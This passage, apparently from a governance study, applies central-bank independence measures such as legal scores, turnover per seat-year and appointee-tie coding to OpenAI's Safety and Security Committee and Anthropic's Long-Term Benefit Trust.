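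Another undertaking, which could close the gap, requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, where the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two corporations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar access among the conditions Delaware secured.

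This right of access is broader than the LTBT's, but it belongs to the Foundation, and the support agreement with the details is unpublished. The SSC therefore scores 0.5 to 1 on **access to information**, and would score 1 if the agreement let the committee use the Foundation's access directly.

The SSC scores 0 to 0.5 on **budget, staff and lawyers**. The Foundation can demand staff and services from the company, and it can afford to hire its own. None of the public documents gives the SSC a budget or the right to choose its own lawyers, so the committee probably has to ask the Foundation's board for both.

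### Who could dissolve the committee

The Foundation's board created the SSC by resolution and could ordinarily abolish it the same way. The California memorandum makes this harder, although its clauses are inconsistent on the point. It provides that the SSC "will be a committee" of the nonprofit and "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Abolishing the committee or cancelling this power without the attorney general's consent would therefore seem to breach the agreement.

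However, the same paragraph requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. This requirement would have little purpose if every material change already needed consent. The memorandum also refers to "any successor committee", so its drafters expected that the board might replace the SSC.

On the most natural reading, the board must keep a committee that has the power to halt releases, but it can narrow the committee's other powers after giving notice, for instance by limiting its review of training or changing the deadline for its decisions. The SSC therefore scores 0.5 on **override routes**. If a court decided that every such change needed the attorney general's consent, this score would be 1 and the average would rise by 0.045.

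The notice gives limited protection because the memorandum sets no minimum notice period for changes to the SSC's authority. OpenAI only has to provide amendments to the SSC's contract "promptly", which might mean after they take effect. By contrast, California must receive 21 days' written notice of certain other steps, such as a change in control of the company, and can hire experts to review them at the Foundation's expense.

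OpenAI's investors cannot directly remove an SSC member, because they elect nobody to the Foundation's board. They can dismiss directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's certificate of incorporation. They may not remove more than a third of those directors in any twelve months. An SSC member who also sits on OpenAI Group's board could lose that seat and remain on the committee.

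Even this indirect route is difficult. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation 26 percent of the company's stock and Microsoft roughly 27 percent when the restructuring closed. If the Foundation voted against a removal, the other holders would need about 90 percent of their combined votes to reach two thirds, and they could not succeed without Microsoft. Later share sales may have reduced the Foundation's stake to around 22 percent, which would lower the figure to about 86 percent. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, because only its Class N shares carry the right to appoint company directors. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated.)

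The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. The Foundation would then lose its control over who directs the company and its veto over several changes to the company's governance. The SSC's halting power does not expressly depend on these shares, but the committee would have to deal with a company board that the Foundation no longer appointed.

### Whether the attorneys general can enforce its powers

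California can take OpenAI to court if the company ignores a halt. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without a public vote.

The Foundation, not OpenAI Group, is the party to the memorandum. In a dispute over a release, the attorney general would probably have to argue that the Foundation had failed to make the company comply. The Foundation can compel compliance through the SSC's contract and through its own power to replace the company's directors.

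Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a different basis for acting, because state law makes her office the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She obtained her terms as conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could also intervene if the SSC failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That would be a check on the committee, so the SSC gets no points for it on the enforcement item.

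The SSC cannot easily go to court by itself because it is part of the Foundation, not a separate legal person, and its approval right comes from a contract between two corporations. The Foundation would normally have to sue, and most of its directors also sit on the board of the company it would be suing. The SSC scores 0.5 on **enforcement** because independent outsiders can sue but the SSC itself probably cannot.

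A lawsuit may also be too slow. A court could order OpenAI to withdraw a model, but it could not undo an attack already carried out with the model or recover a stolen copy. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Its main value may be as a deterrent, since executives who ignored a halt would be breaking a signed agreement with the state where they work.

Senior OpenAI officials must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require meetings with the SSC, so the state could go a long time without hearing directly from the people who review the models.

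### Two boards with almost the same members

The SSC's codes total 3.5 to 7, an average of 0.32 to 0.64. This result depends heavily on treating the Foundation's board as independent, and the membership of the two boards gives reason to doubt its independence.

In September 2026, all of the ten Foundation directors except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says the overlap helps "to avoid fragmented governance". It also means that nearly everyone who can overrule the SSC helps direct the company. The committee itself has the same problem. When it had four members, three must have been company directors.

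The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC, and did not mention a seat on the company's board. If he has none, his appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board.

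California's wording may be stricter, because it requires at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means in office when the deadline arrives. If it means in office when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025, he does not qualify, and one of the directors from that time has to leave the company's board. OpenAI's description, that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, fits the stricter reading. Either way, he and Kolter would be only two of eleven Foundation directors if nobody else has joined or left.

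The mission-only rule also covers company directors, so a person who sits on both boards has the same duty on safety in both roles. OpenAI can therefore argue that the overlap matters less for safety than for other business. Dual directors must also take annual training in their separate duties. But they set the company's strategy and approve its spending, and are likely to hear more often from executives than from the public. A director who has approved an expensive launch plan may find it hard to judge neutrally whether the launch is safe.

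The SSC's result depends most on whether a researcher counts the company's outside directors as part of the overseen party. If so, the Foundation's board becomes part of it too. The SSC then scores 0 on appointment, removal, final word and override routes, and at most 0.5 on access to information. Its average falls to between 0.23 and 0.41, and its lowest code becomes 0.

The Foundation is also an investor. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could push the SSC towards speed when caution would benefit the public. The codebook misses this pressure because it covers who sits on a parent's board but not what the parent owns. The pressure is weaker than if the directors owned the shares themselves,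 since the money would go to charitable work. But a director who wants the Foundation to fund more medical research still has a reason to want a higher share price.

### Which documents would narrow the score

OpenAI has begun the process of going public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* reported in late October that OpenAI planned to list in 2027.

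A public filing would include the company's certificate and bylaws, and probably its contract with the Foundation about the SSC, because companies normally have to file important agreements with their controlling stockholders. That contract could show what triggers a review and whether the committee can stop training. The filing need not include the Foundation's bylaws or the written consent of September 2024, because the Foundation would not be selling the shares. Those two documents contain the rules most likely to protect individual committee members, and OpenAI or the attorneys general would have to publish them separately.

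A public listing could also change the rules. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will remain in force afterward. Anthropic added its founders' share while preparing its own offering, so a score based on a private company's documents may no longer hold after the company lists.

### The two bodies side by side

The LTBT's column uses its 2026 charter. Both columns count only powers in force on the cut-off date.

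| Item | LTBT | SSC | Main reason for the SSC's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | The Foundation's board appoints members |
| Term and renewal | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | No published term |
| Removal | 0–1 | 0–0.5 | The Foundation's board can change its committees |
| Financial and employment ties | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | No published rule keeps executives off the committee |
| Decisions it can make alone | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | Can halt a release, but what triggers a review is unpublished |
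| Final word | 0.5–1 | 0.5 | The Foundation's board can probably reverse a halt |
| Mandate | 0.5 | 1 | Only the mission counts on safety issues |
| Access to information | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | Observer's seat, and access to staff and models through the Foundation |
| Budget, staff and lawyers | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | Resources belong to the Foundation |
| Override routes | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | The Foundation's board can narrow its powers after notice to California |
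| Enforcement | 0.5 | 0.5 | Attorneys general can sue, the committee probably cannot |
| **Average of all items** | **0.18–0.64** | **0.32–0.64** | |
| **Lowest of removal, final word and override** | **0–0.5** | **0–0.5** | |

The SSC's average has a higher minimum than the LTBT's but the same maximum, so the documents do not establish which body is more independent. The comparison also depends on which items a researcher includes. Without the mandate item, the LTBT's average ranges from 0.15 to 0.65 and the SSC's from 0.25 to 0.60, so the LTBT has the higher maximum but still the lower minimum.

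The LTBT and the SSC have equal weakest-link scores but face different main threats. The LTBT would fall to 0 on override routes if Anthropic's founders and executives had enough votes to change the Trust by themselves. The main threat to the SSC is that the directors who can overrule it also run the company. Which position a researcher finds more troubling will depend on whether they worry more about founders' power or about directors overseeing themselves.

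The decisions item also gives the same code to the SSC's power to block releases and the LTBT's power to elect directors, which are useful against different problems. The SSC could stop a dangerous release planned for next week, while the LTBT's trustees might not replace enough directors in time. If a chief executive spent years cutting the safety budget, the trustees could elect directors who would appoint someone else, provided the trustees alone fill enough seats. The SSC could keep blocking releases, but only the Foundation's board can replace the directors who keep that executive in office.

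The table also compares bodies at different levels of their companies. OpenAI's closest counterpart to the LTBT is the Foundation's board, since both choose company directors. The Foundation's board appoints all the directors, while the LTBT's trustees elect a majority at most, but the Foundation's board has given nearly all the seats to its own members. Anthropic's closest counterpart to the SSC is its board's safety and risk committee, but Anthropic is not known to have made any commitment to a state about that committee. Either company could therefore look better than the other, depending on which body a researcher scored at each.

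## Measuring who leaves and who replaces them

The LTBT and the SSC have overlapping scores based on their governing documents, but those documents cannot show whether members stay long enough to use their powers. Economists check this for central banks by counting how often the governor changes, then looking at who took over and why. The same counts are much weaker evidence for AI safety bodies because their histories are so short.

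### How often governors change

The turnover rate of a central bank's governor is the number of changes divided by the number of years observed. Four changes in 20 years give a rate of 0.20, or an average tenure of five years. Cukierman and colleagues calculated this rate for 1950–89 and treated a high one as a sign of low independence. A government that often replaces the governor has many chances to pick someone compliant, and some of the departures are probably dismissals of governors who resisted. A governor who expects to leave office before the government does has little reason to start a policy that takes years to work.

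Elections in most countries are at least four years apart, so governors who stay less than four or five years on average tend to leave before the politicians do. Cukierman and colleagues therefore thought that independence probably starts to decline seriously somewhere between 0.20 and 0.25 changes of governor a year. They reached this threshold by reasoning about elections, not by estimating it from data.

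Annual turnover rates ranged from 0.03 in Iceland, with one change in 29 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, where governors lasted about 13 months on average. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors always offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed. An index scored from legal texts could not have detected this custom. More than half of the developing countries had rates above 0.20, but no industrial country did. The legal term of office and the decade together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in turnover.

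A low rate is harder to interpret, because a subservient governor may stay in office for a long time. Cukierman and colleagues thought this was probably true of Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, which had some of the lowest rates in their data. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) cites supporting evidence from a 2014 study by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, which found that governors affiliated with the party in power stay longer than others.

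Rates measured over short periods also vary widely. Singapore's rose from 0.00 in 1972–79 to 0.60 in 1980–89. The United States' rate fell from 0.25 to 0.10 over the same periods, but the difference is only between two changes in eight years and one change in ten.

### Which departures are a warning sign

A raw count of departures does not distinguish between retirements, better job offers and dismissals. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that replacing a central bank governor soon after a change of government indicates less independence than replacing one at another time. In 1995, Cukierman and Webb followed this up with a measure of political vulnerability, the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a change of central bank governor.

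Later work also weakened the link between turnover and inflation. Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi (2000) collected turnover rates for 82 developing countries in the 1980s and found a relationship with inflation only when they included the countries with very high inflation. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan (2008) examined 137 countries between 1970 and 2004 and found that high inflation itself makes a governor more likely to lose the job, as do elections and political instability. Governments may therefore dismiss governors because inflation is high, which would make turnover partly a result of poor policy rather than its cause. The same ambiguity would arise if members left a safety committee after a serious accident, because they might be leaving in protest or the company might have a good reason to replace them.

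Researchers responded by separating irregular exits from routine ones. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu (2011) split turnover into premature removals and replacements by government allies. According to Bolhuis and colleagues, Vuletin and Zhu found that both kinds raised inflation but routine replacements at the end of a term did not.

Bolhuis and colleagues directly classified the motive for each of 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. They first set aside transitions that followed clear rules and for which the news reported neither displeasure with the outgoing governor nor political favour towards the new one. All three researchers independently read the press coverage of the rest. They counted a transition as politically motivated if the governor was removed early, or if the news suggested friction with the government or a political choice of successor, unless all three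 agreed that the cause was a personal scandal.

This procedure can identify pressure even when an official leaves in line with the law. In 2016 Raghuram Rajan, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, left at the end of his three-year term, so a count of early exits would have missed his case. For two decades, however, every governor had received a two-year extension, and Rajan had faced public attacks in the weeks before.

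Fifty of the 132 transitions, or 38 percent, were politically motivated. The share was 48 percent in emerging markets and 13 percent in advanced economies. Governors who left in politically motivated transitions had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for other departing governors. These tenures correspond to turnover rates of about 0.29 and 0.16 per year, the first above the 1992 threshold and the second below it. Legal independence, measured with Romelli's index, was almost uncorrelated with a country's share of politically motivated transitions.

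The method's main weakness is that it depends on press reports. It will undercount political departures where a government applies pressure privately or a country has few financial journalists. The rule on scandals has the opposite bias, because a doubtful case stays in the political group if even one of the three researchers dissents. Both problems would be worse for a company's safety body, because departures from it attract far less reporting than a central bank governor's.

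### Counting exits on a committee

A committee with several members will lose someone more often than a bank loses its only governor, even if each member is as secure as the governor. If each of five members has a turnover rate of 0.25 a year, the probability that at least one leaves within a year is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.25) = 0.71. The number of departures therefore has to be divided by seat-years. One seat-year is one seat filled for one year, so five members who serve for two years produce ten seat-years.

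Vacant seats don't count toward this total, because nobody is in them to leave. Including them would make turnover look lowest when the body had the fewest members. The share of time that seats are vacant is a separate figure that belongs beside the turnover rate.

The 1992 threshold also needs care when applied to companies, because they have no electoral cycle. The nearest equivalent is the chief executive's tenure. If members usually leave long before the chief executive does, the chief executive can wait for a difficult member to go.

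Counting departures soon after an event works only if the event is rare, such as a change of chief executive or a public dispute over a release. Ordinary model releases are so frequent that almost every departure would fall within four months of one.

### Anthropic's trustees since 2023

Nine people have served as trustees. The count below runs from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic introduced the first five, to 21 October 2026, when it announced the latest appointment. Where only the month of a departure is known, the calculation uses the 15th.

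| Trustee | In office | Seat-years | Reason given for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | September 2023 to present | 3.09 | |
| Jason Matheny | September to December 2023 | 0.24 | To avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, which he led |
| Paul Christiano | September 2023 to April 2024 | 0.57 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 to January 2026 | 2.34 | End of term |
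| Zach Robinson | September 2023 to January 2026 | 2.34 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | 1.38 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | 0.53 | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | 0.28 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | 0.00 | |
| **Total** | | **10.77** | **Five exits** |

Five exits in 10.77 seat-years give a turnover rate of 0.46 exits per seat-year, about twice the central bank threshold. Dario Amodei has been chief executive throughout, so he has outlasted every trustee who left.

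The trustees' one-year terms change the comparison. If every trustee left after one full term, the rate would be 1.00, and the actual rate is less than half that. Argentina's rate of 0.93 was almost four times the 0.25 implied by its governors' four-year term. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the trustees decide on renewal and could keep a colleague for many years.

Why members leave is more informative than how often they leave. In a statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic attributed the first two departures to potential conflicts of interest for Matheny and a government job for Christiano. Matheny's exit probably protected the Trust's independence, since he left before a conflict arose. Christiano could hardly have stayed, because the government institute he joined was set up to test models from companies such as Anthropic.

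Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", and both praised the company's leadership in the same announcement. This praise is weak evidence that they left on good terms, because a company is unlikely to publish a departing trustee's complaints. The wording also doesn't show whether they chose to leave or their colleagues declined to renew them. As the Indian case shows, a coder would have to search earlier press coverage for signs of friction before calling these exits routine.

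Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left during their first year, so their exits were irregular under the definition used for central banks. That gives an irregular exit rate of 0.28. None of the stated reasons involves a dismissal or a disagreement with the company.

Cuéllar's exit is the most relevant to independence. He had been a trustee for six and a half months when Anthropic hired him in August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that he answers to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and manages its relations with governments. The decision tree that Bolhuis and colleagues used would probably class his exit as routine because nobody removed him, so a coder who relied on it could overlook the case. The closest parallel would be a central bank governor who leaves to join the finance ministry.

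Cuéllar's move shows the other trustees that Anthropic might hire them too, and a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid conflict with the executives who would offer it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did his work as a trustee badly, and a company may reasonably want to hire someone it has come to respect. But the Trust appointed Bernanke only 26 days before Cuéllar's new job became public. If Cuéllar was already discussing the job when the trustees chose Bernanke, he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing the date those talks began, or by requiring trustees to wait a year before joining the company. The codebook's item on ties covers employees who join a safety body but not members who leave it for the company, and a future version should cover both.

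### The Trust's empty seats

The Trust had all five trustees for only about three months. After Christiano left, it had three trustees for almost 14 months, until Fontaine joined. It has fallen to three twice more, and has had only three trustees for about 59 percent of the whole period. Seats were empty for 4.67 of a possible 15.44 seat-years, or 30 percent.

The trustees fill the seats themselves, so the vacancies are not clear evidence of interference by the company. The trustees may have been searching carefully, or they may have disagreed with the company about candidates. The plan in July 2026 was to add a fifth trustee, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*, but Cuéllar left first. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two open seats.

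Whatever the cause, a smaller body is easier to influence. A majority takes three votes on a board of five trustees but only two on a board of three. The executives also have fewer people to persuade when the trustees consult them about an appointment.

### What five exits can prove

A rate based on five events is very uncertain. The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that exits happen independently and at a constant average rate. The exact 95 percent interval runs between two expected numbers of exits. The lower is 1.62, the expected number at which five or more exits would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper is 11.67, at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing by the seat-years gives the interval for the rate:

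1.62 / 10.77 = 0.15 and 11.67 / 10.77 = 1.08

The Trust's underlying turnover rate could therefore be as low as 0.15, which would be unremarkable for an industrial country's central bank, or it could be higher than Argentina's. Five or more exits would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the true rate were 0.20, and about 14 percent of the time if it were 0.25. For irregular exits, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.81.

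Other reasonable ways of counting change the estimate but lead to the same conclusion.

| Method | Exits | Seat-years | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled seats from September 2023 | 5 | 10.77 | 0.46 | 0.15–1.08 |
| First trustees in office from May 2023, when the Trust received its shares | 5 | 12.40 | 0.40 | 0.13–0.94 |
| Bahl and Robinson's joint departure counted once | 4 | 10.77 | 0.37 | 0.10–0.95 |
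| Vacant seats wrongly included | 5 | 15.44 | 0.32 | 0.11–0.76 |

The third row deals with linked departures. Two trustees who leave on the same day probably did not decide independently, and if so, the Poisson model makes the interval too narrow.

More time would narrow the interval only slowly. If trustees kept leaving at a rate of 0.46 per seat-year, the lower end of the interval would not pass 0.25 until about 14 exits in 30 seat-years. That would take almost four more years with all five seats filled. By then the early exits might be weak evidence about the current Trust, because the company's structure has already changed once.

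### OpenAI's committee since 2024

The SSC's membership is easiest to establish for 2024, when OpenAI announced each change. The table lists only directors, not the employees who also sat on the first version of the committee.

| Member | Joined | Left, or latest date confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | May 2024 | Left September 2024 |
| Bret Taylor | May 2024 | Left September 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Confirmed September 2024 |
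| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Confirmed September 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Confirmed September 2024 |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Confirmed late 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Confirmed September 2026 |

Altman and Taylor left the committee when OpenAI's board reorganised it in September 2024. Altman's departure made the committee more independent, because he was the chief executive whose decisions it was meant to review. Taylor, who chaired the board, was not an executive but was close to the company's management decisions. In a simple count of exits, both departures would look like warning signs. Exits by executives and other members of the party being overseen should therefore go in a separate column, and the seat-year count should start from the date the committee received its current powers.

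From 16 September 2024 to 21 October 2026, four continuous members and Christiano would have served about 8.5 seat-years in total. Fortune's description of a four-person panel in 2025 fits this, but one member could have replaced another without changing the total. Publishing a rate requires the missing dates for D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone. Until those are filled in, the calculation can only show what the rate would be under each possible set of dates.

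| Exits since September 2024 | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.43 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.00–0.66 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.03–0.85 |

Even if nobody has left the SSC, its underlying departure rate could be above the central bank threshold. A direct comparison with the LTBT would be somewhat more informative. The LTBT accounts for 56 percent of the two bodies' combined seat-years, so if both had the same underlying rate, the probability that all five exits would come from the LTBT is about 5 percent (0.56⁵). A complete SSC roster with no exits would therefore suggest that the SSC is more stable. It would not show that SSC members are more independent, since members who never disagree with the company also have little reason to leave.

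### Who gets the job after a reform

Governments that can no longer easily dismiss a central bank governor may try harder to appoint a loyal one. Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern. They called an appointment politically motivated if the executive chose someone more likely to be loyal to it than committed to the bank's mandate. Bolhuis and colleagues report that Ioannidou's team found more of these appointments associated with reforms that strengthened a bank's operational independence, and that the appointments left the bank less independent in practice.

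The reforms may not have caused the appointments, because governments that adopt reforms may differ from others or face pressures that explain both. Still, the association is a good reason to examine appointments most closely where members are hardest to remove. A developer that made committee members harder to remove would raise the committee's legal score, but would also have a stronger motive to appoint sympathetic people.

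Bolhuis and colleagues recorded each new governor's previous jobs, party membership, ministerial office, and family or party ties to the executive.

| Trait of the new governor | Politically motivated (50) | Routine (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Party member on taking office | 15 | 4 |
| Party member at some earlier time | 25 | 15 |
| Former minister | 11 | 15 |
| Promoted from within the central bank | 15 | 43 |
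| Main career in the private sector | 12 | 4 |
| Holds a PhD | 17 | 50 |

Current party membership is a strong sign of a political appointment, since 15 of the 19 party members came in through politically motivated transitions. But 35 of the 50 politically motivated appointments went to people who were not party members at the time. Ministerial experience hardly distinguishes political appointments from the others. The figures also overstate how well ties predict political motives, because the researchers used news about the incoming governor to classify transitions as political.

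After the announcement of a politically motivated change of governor, short-term interest rates fell, while inflation and economic growth rose. These effects were stronger when the new governor had unorthodox views, but they were still broadly present when those views were orthodox. A well-qualified replacement with conventional views therefore does not fully remove the concern about how the vacancy arose.

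### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Evidence from companies is closer to the case of AI developers than evidence from central banks. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of a company's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. As this share rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, and executive pay increased. The share of directors who were both independent and appointed before the chief executive explained the quality of oversight better than the usual count of independent directors.

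For Anthropic, this measure would always be 100 percent, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began and every trustee arrived later. The share of members whom the company itself selected is more useful. Anthropic's board chose all five of the first trustees, but only Shah remains, so that share has fallen to one in four.

The fall is real progress towards independence, although the company's original choice of trustees still has some influence. The company had selected Shah, Bahl and Robinson, who were the only trustees when Fontaine joined. People tend to choose successors they trust, and the trustees also consult the company on each appointment. The influence of the original choice should weaken with every round of appointments, provided that the company does not effectively pick the candidates.

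The same figure for the SSC depends on how a researcher classifies the Foundation's board, which appoints the members. The share is 100 percent if the board counts as part of the overseen party and zero if it counts as independent, even though Altman votes on the board as a director. On the older measure, D'Angelo stands out because he joined OpenAI's board in 2018, before Altman became chief executive.

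Social ties can also weaken oversight. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, examined what directors at the 100 largest American companies had in common with their chief executives, such as a university, military service, a home region or an academic discipline. By the usual financial and family tests, 87 percent of the boards were independent. Only 62 percent were also socially independent. Those boards paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

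A strict version of this test would be hard to apply to AI safety because the field is small, and many of its experienced researchers have worked for the same few companies or written papers together. A rule that excluded everyone with two such links would leave a safety body with very few technical experts.

### A procedure for coding ties

In the procedure below, coders record the ties each appointee has on the day of appointment and add later changes with their dates. A tie does not automatically count as a disqualification.

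| Type of tie | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Worked for the developer in the past three years, or joins it within a year of leaving the body | Worked for it earlier, or worked closely with a founder elsewhere |
| Money | Holds its equity, or has income or an employer that depends on the developer, its founders or its investors | Received smaller or past payments |
| Personal | Belongs to the family or household of an executive, founder or major investor | Shares two or more institutions with one of them, such as a university or a nonprofit's board |
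| Selection | An executive, founder, investor or company board made the choice | One of them was formally consulted, or had one vote among many |

Ordinary fees for serving on the body do not count, because they give every member the same incentive. Ties to a rival developer go in a separate column because they may bias a member, but not in favour of the developer the body oversees.

Two coders should search the same kinds of sources for each person, for about the same amount of time. Otherwise, famous people and those with long public careers will appear to have more ties because more has been written about them. Coders also need to distinguish "none found" after a full search from "not checked". They should not count agreement as a tie. Cuéllar co-led a study that informed a California law on AI, and Anthropic supported the law, but a shared view on legislation does not make someone dependent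 on the company.

Applied to seven appointments, the procedure gives these provisional codes.

| Member and body | Work | Money | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, LTBT | None known | Check donations to the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Strong: Anthropic's board |
| Christiano, LTBT, 2023 | Weak: former colleague of Dario Amodei | Not checked | Strong: Anthropic's board |
| Cuéllar, LTBT | None known at appointment; strong from August 2026 | Strong from August 2026 | Weak: company consulted |
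| Bernanke, LTBT | None known | Check advisory clients | Weak: company consulted |
| D'Angelo, SSC | None known | Strong: Quora's business with OpenAI | Weak: Altman among the directors |
| Kolter, SSC | None known | Check Gray Swan's customers | Weak: Altman among the directors |
| Christiano, SSC, 2026 | Weak: former employee | Check any remaining equity | Weak: Altman among the directors |

Both bodies have members with possible financial ties that a coder cannot rule out from public career records. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, so a coder would need to know how much of its income comes from OpenAI. Shah's charity could benefit from donations by Anthropic's founders. A coder who investigated only one of these possible ties would unfairly make that body look worse.

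### Bernanke and Christiano

Bernanke has no known history with Anthropic, which describes his career as spent at universities, the Federal Reserve and the Brookings Institution. The investment firms Citadel and PIMCO each announced in 2015 that he would advise them. If either still pays him and owns a significant stake in Anthropic, he has an indirect link to an investor. Otherwise he would have few ties by any of these tests, and as a former central bank chair in his seventies, he probably does not need a future job from the company.

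Bernanke's reputation could strengthen the Trust or mainly benefit the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reports that the Trust's supporters argue his name makes ignoring the trustees more damaging for the company. Cukierman and colleagues wrote that a government may appoint a central bank governor known for independence, then use up that reputation by pursuing policies the public would otherwise distrust. They gave Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, as an example. The two possibilities look identical on the day of the appointment and would differ only when Bernanke disagreed with the company, particularly if he did so in public.

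Christiano has more ties, to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until January 2021, and worked there with Dario Amodei before Amodei left to start Anthropic. The two were also co-authors on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human preferences. Anthropic's board later chose Christiano as one of the Trust's first trustees, and he joined the SSC about two years and five months after leaving the Trust. He mentions neither the OpenAI job nor the trusteeship in his statement on joining the OpenAI board, so a coder who relied on members' own announcements would have missed both.

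He left OpenAI more than five years before his appointment to the SSC, so the job falls outside the three-year limit for a strong tie. Any equity he kept from that job would matter more than the job. His time at the LTBT ties him to a competitor, which could make him harsher on OpenAI or more familiar with the weaknesses both companies share.

Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He also wrote that the committee's other members and OpenAI's leadership were taking the issues seriously. If OpenAI had wanted a compliant committee or a member who would reassure the public, it could have chosen someone less critical. However, one outspoken member cannot block a release if the others vote to approve it.

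The LTBT has lost its expertise in technical AI safety research, which the SSC has just gained. Christiano was the only one of the LTBT's first five trustees who mainly did this research, and none of the four who joined later has that background. The closest is Stubbs, a physicist who uses AI tools in his research and, as Kahn reports, has written about how hard it is to reproduce results obtained with AI. The later trustees have fewer professional ties to Anthropic's founders than Christiano did, but they are less able to check the company's technical claims themselves.

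## What conduct in disputes reveals

Appointments and departures show who sits on a safety body, but not what happens when its members disagree with the company's executives. Economists tried to find this out for central banks by asking people who worked in them.

### The 1992 questionnaire

Cukierman and colleagues supplemented their legal index and turnover rates with a questionnaire for monetary policy specialists in central banks. They received enough answers to score 23 countries for the 1980s. One question concerned conflicts with the government. A bank scored 1 if it had clearly prevailed in some of them, 0 if the government had prevailed every time, and 0.5 in all other cases. The specialists also reported how tight the limits on lending to the government were in practice. A bank scored 0 if the government could easily adjust the limits, even if the law looked strict. Another question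 covered the bank's budget, with scores ranging from 1 if the bank mostly set it to 0 if the government mostly did.

The questionnaire answers often contradicted the legal scores. Italy's central bank scored 0.25 on the legal index but 0.73 on the questionnaire, while Peru's scored 0.43 and 0.22. Across all 23 countries, the two measures were almost unrelated. Among the industrial countries they were related, but the relation was only marginally significant.

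The questionnaire also has weaknesses. The specialists were not a random sample, applied their own standards, and rated banks from the inside. Costa Rica had the second-highest score, 0.81, although it changed its governor every two and a half years on average in the 1980s. Its governors may have got their way while in office, or the respondents may have rated the bank too generously.

### Four questions for a safety body

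The same approach gives four questions about a safety body's conduct. The codes below are a proposal, like those in the codebook.

| Question | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the body refused, delayed or changed a decision at a cost to the company? | Yes, and the executives had wanted something else | It changed a decision, but the cost or the executives' original plan is unclear | The executives prevailed in every known disagreement |
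| Did the outcome hold? | Until the body itself lifted it | The company complied in part | The company reversed it, went around it or changed the rule behind it |
| Did the company tell the body in time? | Early enough to examine the evidence | Before the decision, but too late to examine the evidence | Afterwards, or with misleading information |
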